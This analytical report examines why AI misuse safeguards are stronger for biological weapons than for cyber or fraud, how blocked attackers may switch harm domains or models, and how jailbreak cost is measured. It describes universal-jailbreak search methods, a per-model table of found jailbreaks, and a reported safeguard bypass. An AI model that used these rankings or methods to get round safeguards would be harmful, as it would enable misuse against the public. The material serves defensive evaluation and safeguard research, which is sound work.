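# Uneven AI safeguards across kinds of harm, and where blocked attackers go

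## What misuse safeguards are and why some kinds of harm are better protected

Misuse safeguards are measures that companies building large AI models take to keep people from using them to cause harm. They include training a model to decline certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns, and restricting who may use the model. Developers guard most heavily against help with biological weapons and much less against other harms, such as fraud. Safeguards also differ between companies, so one company's model may fully answer a request that another's declines.

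This unevenness matters if attackers adapt to it. An attacker blocked from causing one kind of harm could use the same model for a less protected kind, but only if they will settle for doing different damage. They could also keep their plan and switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Anyone deciding where safeguard work should go next needs to know whether either kind of switching undoes the stronger protection.

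### The layers around a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can apply several layers of protection.

The first safeguard is refusal training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further on examples of good behaviour, including refusals of dangerous requests. They then adjust it again using ratings, from people or from another AI system, of which answers are better. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. It changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place, according to the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose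 members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An unusual prompt or some further training can therefore still bring out the dangerous knowledge.

The next safeguard is filters on input and output. These are separate AI systems, usually called classifiers, that check what the user writes and what the model produces, and stop the exchange when they detect prohibited content. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, built its classifiers. Staff sorted possible uses into prohibited ones, clearly permissible ones, and ones that could be permissible but are close to harmful uses. They then generated artificial prompts and answers for each category and trained language models on them to tell harmful exchanges from permitted ones. Filters require extra computation and cause over-refusal, where the system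 rejects legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones.

Monitoring systems review exchanges after they happen. Because the user isn't waiting for the result, they can take longer and use more computation than filters, so they detect more misuse, though too late to stop the exchange under review. They can also track an account over time. Frontier Model Forum guidance on cyber misuse gives the example of a user who sends many queries within an hour about increasingly specific attack methods, even if no single query would trigger a filter. Developers can ban such accounts and use what they find to fix the filters. Anthropic aims to make those fixes within days to weeks.

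Access limits control who can use which systems. A developer may release a model to a few vetted partners first, block users in sanctioned countries, or ask for proof of identity. Access rules can also loosen a safeguard. For example, Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from particular filters to avoid blocking legitimate researchers along with everyone else, but still monitors them.

Developers call this arrangement defence in depth, and it assumes that the layers will fail independently. That assumption looks weakest when the filter is a second copy of the model it guards, because a prompt that gets past one copy may well get past the other. The Forum lists this as one way to build a filter.

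Most of these layers exist only on the developer's servers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download this open-weight model and run it privately without filters, monitoring or access checks. The downloaded model still has its refusal training, but the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, notes that basic techniques remove it cheaply. The developer also cannot patch a weakness in copies that other people already hold. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might still work after release, because the model would never acquire the capability. The Institute calls the evidence for this early, and the Forum points out that deciding what to leave out is difficult because knowledge of pathogens also helps people develop vaccines.

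Stealing a model's weights would have the same effect as publishing them. Anthropic therefore introduced its 2025 filters together with more than 100 security controls. One of these limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, which makes the theft of a file as large as a model's weights slow and easier to notice.

### Four terms

A school offers its pupils a homework chatbot and instructs it never to reveal the answers to coming exams.

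A *harm domain* is a kind of harm that people test for or protect against as a unit. The school treats exam cheating in any subject as one domain, and AI developers treat biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud as separate domains.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. For example, a pupil might find an odd phrasing that gets a chatbot to answer one question it should refuse. If the phrasing works for most such questions, it is a universal jailbreak. Studies use different thresholds for this term. Anthropic reserves its most serious label for techniques that extract detailed, accurate and comprehensive information on most questions within a domain.

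*Red-teaming* means testing safeguards by playing the attacker, with the owner's consent. The school might ask a former pupil to spend a week trying to get the answers out, so it can fix any weaknesses before term starts.

*Uplift* is how much more someone can do with the model than with other available means. It changes over time as those other means improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then, before any other tool, would have given an attacker a lot of uplift, but finding it today would give none because every scanner already detects it.

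### How company frameworks choose the domains

Part of the unevenness is deliberate. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, major AI companies committed to identifying and managing the gravest risks from their models and to publishing how they would do it. The resulting documents, often called frontier safety frameworks, mostly rely on capability thresholds. Each threshold describes something a model might become able to do, and the company must add protection once a model can do it. The frameworks are designed to address extreme harm. The Forum's taxonomy counts only "severe and large-scale catastrophic scenarios" as misuse.

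The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for misuse by outsiders in a particular domain, both concerning chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold when it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapons, and the higher one when it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds. The other thresholds concern sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. Anthropic addresses lesser harms through its Usage Policy and other work.

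An earlier version of the policy, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, justified the focus on these weapons by arguing that such help could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to keep pace. The argument about defences distinguishes biology from software, where a model that finds flaws in code is also useful to people who want to repair them.

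All the Forum's members treat advanced cyberattack as a key risk, but their thresholds differ. OpenAI's "high" level includes automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, while Amazon asks whether a moderately skilled person could discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. In the Forum's comparison, only Meta names fraud and scams, and only where they cause widespread economic damage. A framework built around catastrophes barely addresses harms that are individually small but very common, even if the total is large.

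### The biological filters of May 2025

Anthropic first used its heightened safeguards with the model Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule that out and chose to act early. Until then, its standard protection against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons had relied largely on refusal training. The heightened safeguards added real-time filters, closer monitoring, rewards for outsiders who reported universal jailbreaks, and exemptions for vetted users.

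Anthropic said the new deployment measures "do not aim to address issues unrelated to CBRN." According to a footnote in the technical report, the filters at first covered only biological weapons, and the company was still considering whether to extend them to some other CBRN threats. If someone asked the same model for help with a scam, only the older baseline protections applied.

Anthropic also left out jailbreaks that are not universal, and single facts that anyone can look up. Its advisers believed that making such a weapon takes a long time and can fail at many points, so a model would contribute mainly through repeated help. A jailbreak that unlocks one answer does not help an attacker much, so the designers concentrated on jailbreaks that keep working.

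The reasoning is sound for biology but does not apply well to cyberattacks, where one answer can be enough. Anthropic's later draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks accounts for this by letting staff raise the rating of a narrow, unreliable technique if it yields a single critical flaw in widely deployed software. A developer who retrained the biological filter on cyber examples would still have to decide what to do about narrow jailbreaks.

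The UK AI Security Institute says protection varies within a model partly because of specialised components like these. Its testers have often found jailbreaks much easier to develop outside biology.

### Why cyber came later

The Institute's other explanation is that a domain with few legitimate uses may be easier to block without making the product less useful. The Forum warns that biological filters can still reject ordinary scientific questions. But security questions come up all the time in everyday programming, and an attacker and a defender can make the same request. Whether that request is harmful often depends on who is asking and whether the target's owner has agreed, neither of which is visible in the text a filter checks.

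Anthropic extended its heightened safeguards to cyber misuse in steps. In April 2026 it released Claude Opus 4.7, which automatically blocked prohibited and high-risk cyber requests. Anthropic chose to try the new filters on this model, which was weaker at hacking than its most powerful one, and had also experimented with reducing its hacking abilities during training. In June it released Claude Fable 5. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, that model's filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its outputs. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards.

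The scaling policy in force the following month still had no separate cyber threshold. A domain can evidently get heavy protection without one if a model's abilities there become alarming enough and the company assigns staff to the problem. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. That fits the Institute's view that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources a developer invests, and much less on the model's capability.

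As Anthropic set them out in July 2026, Fable 5's cyber filters distinguish four kinds of request:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests; writing code that exploits a flaw | Block, until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
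| Benign | Debugging; installing patches; analysing logs | Allow |

Most of the deliberate over-refusal falls in the third row. Anthropic sets the filters to let a request through only if it looks clearly safe, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Days after the release, the US government put export controls on the model, having learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the uplift was small, but it still trained a new filter. The filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

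At launch, the filters for all domains combined intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the user may still get an answer. Still, the blocks can be hard for outsiders to understand. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) described running into the April filters when asking Claude about new configuration options in git, a common tool for tracking changes to code.

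Anthropic has had to build up the access layer to give defenders their tools back. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access as of October 2026. Individuals can apply for the lowest tier with a government identity document. The middle tier is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, and allows up to 75 users by default. The highest is for tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government. All this takes staff, paperwork and waiting time, which a developer avoids in a domain where almost nobody has a good reason to ask for access.

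Even this broad cyber filter, part of the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever put on a model, covers only some ordinary crime. Phishing that delivers malicious software is on the prohibited list. Fraud and scams without malware or another cyber element are out of scope, as is most financial and cryptocurrency crime, so the filter doesn't cover a scam email that only asks for a bank transfer. Anthropic says that separate filters block some of the out-of-scope activities, but does not specify which.

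## When total protection equals the protection of the weakest point

A system is only as secure as its weakest point if a breach there exposes everything else. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) applies this argument to networks of AI systems that share tools. One server with poisoned tool descriptions can compromise every system that connects to it, so good security at the major companies is not enough. Safeguards against different kinds of misuse are not connected in this way. A hole in a model's fraud safeguards does not open one in its biological safeguards, so Anthropic's filters against biological weapons can protect the public better than whatever stops the same model from writing a scam email. It takes some theory to see when the weakest-link argument still applies without such a connection.

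### Minimum, sum and maximum

Economists traditionally assumed that separate contributions to a shared good add up. Hirshleifer (1983) described other possibilities in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that any one member provides, while under a best-shot rule everyone gets the largest.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer systems and explains them with city walls. The strength of a single wall can depend on the sum of all the builders' work. If the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs over the lowest stretch, the city's protection depends only on the height of that stretch. If the city has several walls, its protection depends only on the highest one.

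The rule affects who will do the work. In Varian's model, each participant weighs the benefit of a working system against the cost of effort. When efforts add up, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and the others free-ride, enjoying the protection without contributing. The same happens in the best-shot case. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort, so the participant with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone. If costs differ between participants, a larger group is more reliable when efforts add up but less reliable under the weakest-link rule, because each newcomer may be the new weakest member.

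Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory on people and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot. Free riding is less tempting when it also lowers the free rider's own protection. This doesn't help much if one participant has little to lose. For that case, Varian proposes a legal standard of care. If the system fails, anyone who fell short of the standard pays for the others' losses, and anyone who met it pays nothing.

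How misuse safeguards combine depends on whether an attacker must beat all of them or only one. An attacker who has to get past both refusal training and a filter faces at least the stronger of the two. If the layers fail independently, as defence in depth assumes, and each lets through one attempt in ten, together they let through one in a hundred. But an attacker who could get the same help from any of several models only has to beat the weakest, so the minimum rule applies.

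Separate kinds of harm are not like links in a chain, because a successful fraud does not damage the people whom the biological safeguards protect. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* treats a "weakest target" game separately from the weakest-link game. A broken link harms everyone who depends on the chain, but an attacker who picks out the weakest target may leave the others unharmed.

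### Many ways into one domain

The minimum rule fits best inside a single harm domain, where many different jailbreaks lead to the same help and an attacker can use the easiest. When the developer blocks that one, attackers look for the next easiest. Böhme and Moore (2010) call this the "iterated weakest link" and model it as a game played in rounds. A defender faces 25 possible threats and can buy a defence against each, but has only a rough idea of which attack is cheapest. The attacker knows the true costs, takes the cheapest open route in each round, and does not attack if no route is profitable.

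If the defender has to buy everything at the start, moderate uncertainty about the attacker's costs leads it to buy slightly more defences, 12 instead of 11. High uncertainty leads it to buy none, because it can no longer tell where the money would help. A defender who can add defences later does better by starting with fewer and repairing what the attacker exploits. Under moderate uncertainty, this defender starts with nine and suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%, but the return on security spending rises from 31.2% to 52.8%. At the lowest level of uncertainty where a defender who must buy everything at the start buys nothing, one who can add defences later still starts with seven and suffers attacks in 15.7% of rounds.

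In these calculations each attack costs the defender $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million, so the defender can afford to learn from attacks. A developer can't take that approach to biological weapons. Red-teaming partly solves this problem, since a hired tester can find the easiest route before an attacker uses it. Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's losses, and a developer's losses may be small compared with the harm misuse does to other people.

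In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) work out mathematically whether the repairs ever finish. They assume that testers have at least a fixed chance ε of finding each open attack in every round, that repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them. For a fixed list of N attacks, the probability that any is still open after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, 991 rounds are enough to be 95% sure of closing them all.

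The result changes if the list keeps growing, for example as models accept longer conversations. The defender can then eventually repair every attack and still have some attack open at every moment. The result also assumes that repairs last, but further training can weaken a model's earlier protection. So even the best-guarded domain will probably have a weakest point at any time, and the useful measure is how hard it is for an attacker to find it.

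### Attackers who choose among domains

An attacker choosing between kinds of harm considers how much each is worth to them as well as how easy it is. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, describes a model of this choice developed with Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson. A defender divides resources among several assets, and the attacker sees the division and attacks one of them. The assets can be places or kinds of attack, such as a nuclear and a biological attack on the same city, so the model also suits harm domains. The attacker picks the option with the highest probability of success multiplied by its value to the attacker. A well-protected target can therefore be more attractive than a poorly protected one if the attacker values it enough.

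Two formulas cover the extreme cases. Let *n* be the number of attackers in a domain, *s* the probability that one of them succeeds, and *d* the damage from a success. If every attacker sticks to one domain, the expected loss is a sum over the domains:

L = n₁s₁d₁ + n₂s₂d₂ + …

If instead all M attackers are free to move, they go wherever *s* times *v* is highest, where *v* is the value of a success to them. The expected loss depends only on the domain they choose:

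L = M × s × d, for the domain with the highest s × v

When attackers want exactly the damage the defender fears, *v* equals *d*, and the loss is *M* times the largest *s* × *d*.

Here *s* covers the whole attempt, including the parts that don't involve AI. A filter that stops half of all jailbreaks does not halve *s* if the people it stops can get much of the same help elsewhere.

Suppose a successful attack does 100 units of damage in domain A and 20 in domain B, and attackers succeed with probability 0.10 in A and 0.40 in B. The expected damage per attempt is 10 in A and 8 in B, so attackers who want to do damage prefer A even though B is much weaker.

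With one fixed attacker in each domain, the expected loss is 10 + 8 = 18. Halving the success probability in A reduces the expected loss to 5 + 8 = 13.

Suppose both attackers can now move. They start in A, where the expected loss is 2 × 10 = 20. After the same improvement, the expected loss per attacker is 5 in A and 8 in B, so both go to B and the total is 2 × 8 = 16. A prediction that assumed they would stay in A would have been 10. The improvement still reduced the loss by 4, but all of that reduction came from lowering A's success probability from 0.10 to 0.08. Below 0.08, the attackers leave, and even making A impregnable would not reduce the loss further.

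Starting with the weakest domain would have been worse. Halving only the success probability in B keeps both attackers in A and the loss at 20. Reducing the loss to 10 requires both improvements.

Powell (2009) proved in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* that a defender who must commit resources before the attacker chooses a target should make the attacker's best option as poor as possible, even if the two sides value the targets differently. In the example, this means making A and B equally attractive to the attackers. A successful attack in A does five times as much damage, so its probability of success should be a fifth of B's. A good allocation can therefore leave some safeguards weaker than others, and uneven success rates across domains don't by themselves show that a developer has neglected one.

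### Fixed and mobile attackers together

Real attackers are likely to be a mixture. If a share *m* of them is mobile, the expected loss is a weighted average:

L = m × (loss if all are mobile) + (1 − m) × (loss if all are fixed)

*Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) applies a formula of this form to terrorism. Its "strategic" attacker responds to the defences, while its "non-strategic" attacker strikes each target with a given probability whatever the defender does.

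The table below applies the weighted average to domains A and B, always with two attackers. In the half-mobile column, one attacker is mobile and the other is equally likely to be fixed in A or in B.

| Success in A | Success in B | Loss, both fixed | Loss, half mobile | Loss, both mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 13 | 14.5 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 9 | 12.5 | 16 |
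| 0.10 | 0.20 | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |

In the third row, the defender has cut the success probability in A by far more than half. The extra hardening doesn't reduce the loss any further if both attackers are mobile, but it reduces the loss from 14.5 to 12.5 in the half-mobile case. Further hardening of A helps as long as some attackers are committed to A, though less than it would if no attackers could move.

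Shan and Zhuang applied their model to 47 US urban areas, using estimates of the property damage that terrorism might cause in each. The budget was the $675 million in federal security grants that these areas received in 2004. In one example, the attacker was strategic with probability 0.8 and otherwise equally likely to strike New York or Chicago. The best plan spent everything on six areas, with about $298 million going to New York and only half a million to Philadelphia. Under this plan, an attack on any of the six had the same expected damage, about $21 million, but it would succeed about 5% of the time in New York and more than 99% in Philadelphia. Boston, with $18 million at stake, got nothing because even undefended it was a less attractive target than those six.

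When Shan and Zhuang lowered the probability of a strategic attacker to 0.5, the plan moved money to New York and Chicago from the other four areas. They also compared two mistaken planners, one who treats every attacker as strategic and one who treats every attacker as non-strategic. In their main examples, the first planner did at least as well as the second unless the probability of a non-strategic attacker was above 0.73, and in some examples the threshold was higher. This is a reason to allow for movement when nobody knows how mobile the attackers are. But the result does not hold in general, because in extreme cases the threshold fell below 0.5, and the model assumes that attackers and the government place the same value on each city.

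### Mobility, motives and the cost of switching

Blocked attackers' movement between domains and their movement between models need separate estimates. Someone who runs romance scams may have no interest in pathogens but be willing to try a different model the same afternoon. Weak safeguards against pathogen misuse therefore don't reduce the protection against this person's scams, but that protection is close to what the least protected available model provides.

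How much the attackers value each success matters just as much. In the example of the two mobile attackers, suppose the success probability in A is halved as before. If they value a success in B at only 5, an attempt there is worth 2 to them, while an attempt in A is still worth 5. They stay in A, and the loss falls all the way to 10. But if they are after money and value a success in A at 10 and in B at 20, they were in B from the start, and the loss is 16 both before and after the improvement. An AI developer's biological safeguards could be in either position, and no one can tell which from test results for the model.

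Hardening a domain can increase the total loss only if the attackers' goals differ from the damage the defender fears. Suppose the attackers value a success in A at 60 and in B at 20. At the original success probabilities, an attempt has an expected value to them of 6 in A and 8 in B, so they choose B and the loss is 16. Lowering B's success probability to just above 0.30 reduces the loss to about 12, but lowering it to 0.20 makes both attackers switch to A, which raises the loss to 20. Bier describes an asset in B's position as "too secure".

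A single defender responsible for both domains would stop just above 0.30. A team responsible only for B would keep going, because its own losses end once the attackers leave. Bier finds that separate defenders spend more in total than one central defender would, because each has a reason to push attackers towards the others. This is the reverse of Varian's free-riding problem, in which separate participants do too little. The same AI developer could have an incentive to free-ride on industry-wide work and also to overspend on making its own model less convenient for attackers than a rival's.

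Uncertainty about attackers' motives also affects whether any domain should go unprotected. In Bier's model, the defender often does best by leaving low-value assets undefended and concentrating on a few attractive ones. Nikoofal and Zhuang studied a defender who knows only upper and lower limits for the attacker's valuations. According to a later article also titled *Choosing what to protect*, that defender leaves nothing undefended. Bier's model excludes hackers who prefer well-defended systems because they enjoy the challenge. Some people jailbreak AI models for the same reason, and a stronger filter may attract them.

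After the improvement to A in the original example, an attacker gains 8 − 5 = 3 by moving to B. If that gain doesn't justify learning a new kind of crime, finding new accomplices or buying different equipment, the attacker stays in A and the loss is 10. Bier also considers attackers who have an alternative to attacking. If that alternative is worth 9 to them, they would have attacked A when it offered 10, but now they attack neither domain and the loss falls to zero. The same safeguard, which halves the success probability in A, can therefore leave a loss of 16, 10 or zero, depending on how hard it is for attackers to switch and what else they could do.

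Some measures depend less on those facts. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) includes border defence and intelligence work, which protect every site at once if they succeed. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalents are probably identity checks and account bans that apply to every request. With two mobile attackers, a measure that cut success by a fifth in both domains would reduce the loss from 20 to 16, as much as halving success in A alone. With fixed attackers, it would reduce the loss from 18 to 14.4. The developer wouldn't need to know which domain the attackers preferred, although the attackers could still switch to another developer's model.

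Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using attacker-defender games to decide how to assign human evaluators of AI models to domains such as coding, medicine and law. One unsolved problem they list is how to learn attackers' behavior from scarce records such as jailbreak logs.

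## Measuring protection by the effort needed to defeat it

A pass-or-fail test can't show how hard a model's weakest point is to find, because most systems get the same result. By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so all of them fail by a strict standard, though nearly all pass by a lenient one. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, put 360 harmful requests to four leading models, ten times each and without any jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counted a request as answered if any of the ten attempts produced harmful help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered one of the 360 requests. When the team then tried jailbreaks, it found more than 200 universal ones for Gemini and none for GPT.

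That difference shows up only in the *cost to jailbreak*, the money or expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for a given model and domain. This cost also matters more directly to an attacker. As in Böhme and Moore's game, a safeguard that raises this cost can deter some attackers even if it can be broken. Refusal scores have other uses. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. The index helps people choose a product but doesn't measure how much money or time it takes to get around the refusals.

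### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures a safeguard's strength by the hours of expert work needed to defeat it. Its December 2025 report compares two tests, carried out six months apart on leading systems, in which testers looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes in the earlier test, because a publicly known attack worked, and more than 7 hours in the later one, where they had to develop a new attack. The two jailbreaks performed about equally well once found, so the roughly 40-fold difference is in the time taken to find them.

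The comparison may understate the improvement. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's testing, Davies (2025) says the testers' methods became more sophisticated each time defenders made progress. The people who spent 7 hours therefore probably knew more than those who spent 10 minutes. But each figure describes a single search, and luck affects how long any search takes. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

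Seven hours is only a working day, which would hardly delay a committed group with an expert of this kind. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer, so the safeguard is probably most effective against people who lack both skill and patience.

Davies also reports that, for one model, the team needed about 5 hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The 5 hours applied to a fairly narrow category of biological requests that the developer had set out to guard against. Across recent models from different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. These figures are illustrations, not averages, but they give a sense of how much time an attacker could save by switching. An attacker set on biology could cut the search from about 5 hours to about 30 minutes by choosing another provider. One who would settle for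 a different harm could stay with the same model and need only about 10 minutes.

Even measuring the time needed to defeat safeguards in a single domain can miss gaps. The UK AI Security Institute found that coverage varies between requests in the same category, and that some models answer certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

Protection also depends on the type of access. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The more recent *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain tested. The model's safeguards were about equally weak in all of them. The Institute points out that hosted models can have similar problems if a developer lets customers train them further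 or offers an interface without some of the usual filters.

### Capability and invested effort

The UK AI Security Institute used attacks collected in a public red-teaming competition to test whether more capable models are harder to fool. It compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). GPQA is a flawed measure of capability, as Davies says, and a noisy measure makes any correlation look weaker. Still, an effect of this size can't explain a 40-fold change in six months.

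A more capable model can be easier to attack if its filters don't improve with it, because the model may interpret exchanges that the filters can't.

FAR.AI's tests add a reason not to rely on a model's own ability to recognize harmful requests. Timm and colleagues asked each of the four models to classify the 360 requests as harmful or harmless. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 labelled 359 of them harmful, but it was still the easiest of the four to jailbreak.

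The Institute attributes stronger protection to the effort companies invested. Its evidence is that, between tests, companies added filters, trained models differently, and looked harder for universal jailbreaks. This evidence doesn't measure what they spent. The FAR.AI results also fit this explanation. Anthropic had deployed layered defences since May 2025 and OpenAI since July 2025, and a year later only their models held up.

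### How FAR.AI tested the models

The 360 requests consist of 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for specific technical information without stating a harmful purpose, and the other half are less technical but make the harmful purpose plain. Two outside experts reviewed each technical request and suggested changes if it wasn't viable or could pass as legitimate. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal only if it succeeds on at least 75% of a domain's requests, so it has to work on both kinds.

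The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online communities. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,500 combinations, which it calls variants. It drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

Running every variant on every request would have taken 2.16 million attempts across four models. The team instead used a funnel with three stages, applied separately to each model and domain:

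1. Try the variant on 8 requests from the domain, and continue if it works on at least 4.
2. Try it on 24 new requests, and continue if it works on at least half.
3. Try it on all 72 requests, and count it as universal if it works on at least 54.

Stage 1 needs 240,000 attempts for four models, about a ninth of the full number. It should discard few good variants. A variant that works on exactly three-quarters of requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least 4 out of 8.

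Three automated graders checked whether each answer complied with the request, whether it was relevant, and how much of a prepared list of harmful details it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it met all three thresholds. To check the graders, FAR.AI staff labelled 600 answers by hand and rechecked every disagreement. The graders matched the final labels 89% of the time. They wrongly counted 2.3% of the harmless answers as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

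### Results by model and domain

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average spending per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Each jailbreak in the table is universal in at least one domain. Expertise made a large difference against the two weak models. About 77% of the expert's variants worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Expertise didn't help against the two strong models, at least with these building blocks.

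The test settings can't explain the gap between the models. More reasoning before an answer generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, and Grok and Gemini ran at their highest reasoning level throughout, while Timm and colleagues initially screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium. They also tested the earlier models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak for those either.

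Even the weak models were better protected against biological jailbreaks. The random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four, and the expert's variants produced none for Grok 4.5. The most likely reason is that the developers put filters in front of their models for biology and not for much else. When the team sent the plainly harmful biological requests without a jailbreak, Google's system blocked 100% of them before Gemini produced any text, and SpaceXAI's blocked 83.3%. Neither system blocked any of the cyber requests at that stage. The models themselves refused nearly all of the cyber requests, but refusal was the main obstacle left, and jailbreaks often overcame it.

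Filtering requests before a model generates text is only one way to protect a domain. OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked under 3% of the chemical requests at that stage, but the team found no universal chemical jailbreak.

The graders may have made protection in biology look stronger than it was. They missed a third of the real successes in that domain, compared with 11.4% in cyber. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biological requests would be recorded as working on about 48, below the 54 needed to count. The misses can't have been perfectly even, because some jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3 reached the threshold in biology. Still, a count of zero jailbreaks is weaker evidence of protection in biology than in cyber, and the high share of blocked requests is a better reason to believe that biological protection was stronger.

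The change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 is a small example of a developer's protection improving in only one domain. The expert's variants included 10 universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Timm and colleagues found about as many as before or more, and the random search found more overall, so there is no sign that the improvement in biology carried over. The drop from 10 to 0 may also exaggerate the progress in biology, since a jailbreak that falls from 76% to 74% is no longer counted.

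A single jailbreak sometimes defeated safeguards in several domains. Most jailbreaks from the random search were universal in only one domain, but the expert's variants were much more likely to work in three or more. An attacker with a jailbreak that works in several domains can switch to another of those kinds of harm without further jailbreaking effort, although the rest of the new plan may still require a lot of resources.

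The most practical finding for red-teamers may be that random and expert variants exposed the same weak points. Timm and colleagues compared the two sets' average success rates for Grok and Gemini in each of the five domains. Across these ten combinations, the Spearman correlation was 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings. An automated search could therefore show where to send scarce experts. However, both searches used the same building blocks, and one person chose the expert variants and had to divide them evenly among the main types of attack. An expert free to invent something new might find weaknesses elsewhere. The comparison also covers only the two models whose safeguards failed, so it doesn't show whether an automated search can rank the domains of a well-protected model.

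### From test results to a price

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is an average over the 63 jailbreaks the random search found, which implies total spending of about $3,650. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, also gives an average of $24 for Grok's cyber domain, the lowest figure for any domain. But an attacker doesn't need dozens of jailbreaks, and many of those found are slight variations on each other. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate what an attacker would spend to find the first one.

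They imagine an attacker who works through a pool of candidates in random order. The attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the survivors on about 100 requests to be sure that they are reliable. The search stops at the first candidate that passes. The expected cost is

C = p × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R

Here *p* is the price of one attempt, *s* is the average chance that a candidate passes the quick screen, and *N* is the number of candidates in the pool. *W* is the sum of every candidate's chance of passing both the screen and the full test, so N / W is the average number of candidates the attacker has to go through. *R* corrects for near-duplicates, and is 1 if the successful candidates are all different and rises as they become more alike.

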